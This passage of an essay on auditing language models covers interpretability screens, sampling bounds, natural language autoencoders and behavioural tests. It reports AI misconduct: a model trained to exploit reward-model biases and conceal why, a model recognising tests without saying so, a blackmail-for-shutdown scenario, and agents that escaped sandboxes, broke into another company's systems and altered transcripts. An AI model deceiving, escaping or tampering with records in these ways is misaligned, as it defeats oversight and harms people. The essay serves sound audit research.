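Access to the weights helps with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, because the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is present. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and some of their methods worked from the weights. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the test models, some of which had backdoors. But it requires an earlier version without the behaviour, which doesn't exist if the behaviour came from the original training.

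A screen can also miss a mechanism spread across many components that each have a small effect. Suppose 100 components each raise the score of a harmful action by 0.02 logits, and the screen discards any component with an effect below 0.05 logits. It would discard all 100, even though together they add 2 logits, enough to raise the action's probability from 1% to about 7%.

The team could remove everything below the threshold at once, but that would probably damage much else. A gentler test removes a random tenth of the small components at a time. Each tenth would contain about ten of the 100. Removing it would change the score by about 0.2 logits, four times the threshold, if the effects of the other components in it roughly cancel out. Adversarial parameter decomposition uses a more demanding test, in which an adversary searches for damaging combinations. All of these tests need inputs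 that involve the harmful action.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose the screen leaves 300 important components without an explanation, and the team has time for 60. It draws them at random, explains all 60 and finds them harmless. If $H$ of the 300 are harmful, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none in the sample})=\frac{\binom{300-H}{60}}{\binom{300}{60}}$$

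This probability is 5.1% for $H=13$ and 4.1% for $H=14$. The team can therefore rule out 14 or more harmful components at 95% confidence, but not 13. If there are 13, they are all among the 240 components the team hasn't studied.

| Components studied, all harmless | Most harmful components that remain possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 27 |
| 60 | 13 |
| 150 | 4 |
| 240 | 1 |
| 285 | 0 |

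Studying a small random sample of the unexplained components can show that harmful ones aren't common, but showing that there are none requires studying nearly all of them. If only one of 300 components were harmful, an audit would have to study 285 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The calculation also assumes that the team would recognise a harmful component if it drew one. If the team would recognise one only 80% of the time, the 13 becomes 16. The team will probably also fail to explain some of the 60, and it can't swap these for easier ones. If ten remain unexplained, it has to allow that all ten could be harmful.

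### Harm that depends on a combination

Harm may depend on several components together, but the analysis so far treats it as a property of single components. For example, one component might represent that a test has failed, and another that the user can't see the test results. Both are useful in an honest assistant. The harm would come from whatever makes the assistant leave the failure out of its report when both are active.

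A sample of 60 components from 300 contains 1,770 of the 44,850 possible pairs, or 3.9%. If the harm depends on one particular pair, the sample will probably miss at least one member. If it depends on a particular set of three, the chance of drawing all three is 0.8%. Even a team that drew the whole set could study each member separately and correctly call each one harmless.

A count of components can also overstate the number of separate problems, because an autoencoder may split one mechanism into a dozen features. "Up to 13 harmful components" could therefore mean 13 problems or one. Cammarata thinks most neurons are understandable but acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

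For these reasons, I would not rest an audit on a count.

A team can also start from a particular harm, such as the model hiding a failed test, and look for any set of components that changes how often it happens.

### A model with a hidden objective

To test how well auditors can find a problem that is known to exist, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to have a hidden objective and asked teams to investigate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it was made. First, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training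 then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model has learned about these supposed biases and is exploiting them. Finding the chocolate alone is not enough. Three of the four teams in the 2025 exercise succeeded. The fourth had no access to the weights or the training data.

This was a qualified success for audits with internal access. In a later experiment, AI agents replaced the auditors. They could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. In a real audit, such text might be extremely rare or nonexistent.

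### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which the same researchers published in May 2026, doesn't divide activity into components at all. The copy of the model that puts an activity vector $h$ into words, called the verbalizer, writes up to about 500 tokens. The copy that rebuilds the vector, called the reconstructor, sees only this description and produces $\hat h$. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

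$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average vector. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 first brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

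This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

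Another experiment tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the model's activity, and got odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured a cause of the behaviour, although the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce in the public version of the model.

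### Does the model suspect a test?

The most useful result for auditors is evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined and didn't mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activity included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activity at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model's output never expressed a suspicion of being tested. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% on ordinary conversations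 with users.

The percentage of transcripts flagged can overstate or understate how often the model believed it was being tested. The method checks 50 tokens per transcript, so an error on one token in a thousand would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. Comparisons between percentages are more trustworthy. Making prompts more realistic lowered the percentage flagged or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations the researchers tried.

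This gives an audit direct evidence about whether the inputs could have revealed the harm. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the same transcripts contain signs that the model detected the test.

### How reassuring is a search that finds nothing?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their method to AI agents auditing the model with the hidden objective. According to Anthropic, when the agents had no training data, those with an NLA found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor could have described each feature correctly and still missed the objective.

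A success rate of 15% is a large improvement, but it also means that a search of this kind misses the objective at least 85% of the time. Suppose a team starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has such an objective, and the search never accuses an innocent model. After a search that finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.85}{0.10\times0.85+0.90}\approx 8.6\%$$

Ten independent failures would bring it down to about 2%, but ten runs of the same tool aren't independent. For example, an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the model's specific habits but never the reward models behind them, however many descriptions it produced. An NLA at an earlier layer did find the reward models.

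The 15% comes from one artificial model and one strict definition of success, so we cannot assume it holds for every audit. An auditor who missed the motive might still have noticed enough odd behaviour to delay a release. In any audit, "we found nothing" means little without an estimate of how often the same search finds something that is there.

### The residue of a method without components

An NLA doesn't list unexplained components, but with a score between 0.6 and 0.8, its descriptions fail to recover 20% to 40% of the variance. As with other reconstruction errors, the size of the unrecovered part doesn't determine how much it matters.

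Some claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but false claims about a related subject also helped, so a good reconstruction can rest partly on false statements. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so Anthropic tries to confirm the important ones with other methods.

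A model may also contain information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger other tools can detect but the model can't state. Each description covers the model's state at one layer and one token, and doesn't explain how the model computed that state or how later layers use it. Reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so an audit would leave most of a long coding-agent session unread.

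This residue is harder to investigate than a list of features because 30% of the variance isn't divided into items, so a team can't draw 60 of them at random. The team can at least report the reconstruction score on the transcripts it audited. The NLAs for Claude learned mostly from ordinary text, and their average score there could be good even if they score poorly on the few tokens where an agent decides to conceal something. It would be sensible to look at those tokens first.

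### Full decomposition as the route to assurance

Researchers disagree about whether to reduce the unexplained part of a network or work around it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An auditor would need to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs to say that the network contains nothing harmful. A test suite of any size can't make this possible, because it contains only situations that someone thought of.

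Cammarata's essay is the most optimistic recent defence of this ambition. In the last layer of an old image classifier, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. If something similar holds for language models, developers may be able to make them easier to audit without making them smaller. Others are much less hopeful. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

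The case for full decomposition is strongest as a long-term research goal, because nobody can fully decompose a network in time for a release decision next month.

### Answering specific safety questions

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning to specific safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks whose results researchers can check. The team also advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He is quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* as saying that he doesn't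 expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees that some people want.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey explains that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to particular decisions.

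The results above support this approach. Anthropic's researchers found the faulty Russian training data without a complete account of the model, and they probably would not have found it yet if they had insisted on one. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging research by performance on a measurable task will crowd out work that produces understanding. It adds that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description, and the verbalizer can invent the reasoning it is supposed to reveal. This criticism is too harsh, since NLAs made auditors several times as successful, but it is a good reason to keep funding work on components as well.

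### Behaviour as the main evidence

Behavioural tests have the advantage of measuring the harm itself. If the coding assistant hides no failed tests in 5,000 sessions, the team can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 0.06% of similar sessions. No internal method gives such a clear number. Behavioural evidence is also what investigators usually have. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it for six days, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

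The incident also shows the weaknesses of this evidence. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones. The main model was no longer available to question, and as far as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody had examined its internal activity.

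Tests can mislead even when nobody tampers with the record. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model would score reassuringly low on a question-and-answer test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes training methods that treat the model as a black box, since they offer few guarantees for new situations or hostile inputs.

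On present evidence, release decisions should be based mainly on behavioural tests. Internal evidence is most useful for checking whether those tests can be trusted and for suggesting harms to test for. Internal evidence alone can't yet justify a release, though it can justify stopping one if it reveals something alarming that other methods confirm.

### Legal duties to audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit requirement does not necessarily require auditors to look inside a model. An auditor can use documents, test results and interviews to check whether a company followed its safety procedures. Judging whether a model has a hidden aim takes much more access, preferably including the weights, the internal activity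 and the training data.

An auditor who is supposed to answer the second question should therefore agree on access with the developer beforehand. The agreement should also require the developer to keep the exact version of the model, so that investigators don't lose the ability to query it, as METR did.

### What an auditor should disclose

A reader of an audit needs to know what the search could have missed. For the coding assistant, an invented disclosure might look like this:

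| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | Weights, activity and fine-tuning data for the release version; no original training data |
| Coverage | Features rebuild 88% of MLP output on the audited sessions; attention weights not explained |
| Unexplained components | 300 of 2,000 important ones, each with a status label and a record of what the team tried |
| Random sample | 60 studied and found harmless; up to 13 harmful ones possible at 95% confidence |
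| Combinations | 2,000 of 44,850 pairs tested |
| Inputs | 5,000 coding sessions, all in English and under two hours |
| Suspicion of tests | Signs in 20% of test sessions and 1% of real ones |
| Detection rate | The same search found 3 of 20 hidden aims planted in copies of the model |

The detection rate is probably the most informative entry, though most auditors would be tempted to omit it. To measure it, one group plants hidden aims in copies of the model and another group, which doesn't know what they are, runs the audit. The rate is only a rough guide because planted aims may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

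With this disclosure, the team can report that the assistant hid no failed tests in 5,000 sessions, that the team found no mechanism for hiding them, and that its search would probably miss most hidden aims. The team can't conclude that the assistant has no harmful aims. Someone deciding on the release could reasonably let the assistant write code, require review before it deploys that code, and monitor long sessions, which the audit didn't cover.

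One objection to reporting unexplained components is that a developer that reports 300 may look worse than a competitor that reports none because it never looked. Developers could also shrink the number by raising the threshold for "important" or lowering the standard for an acceptable explanation. Auditors can limit this by fixing both before the screen begins and reporting how the count changes under stricter and looser settings. Recipients of the audit should treat a missing count as unfavourable, so that developers gain nothing by not looking.
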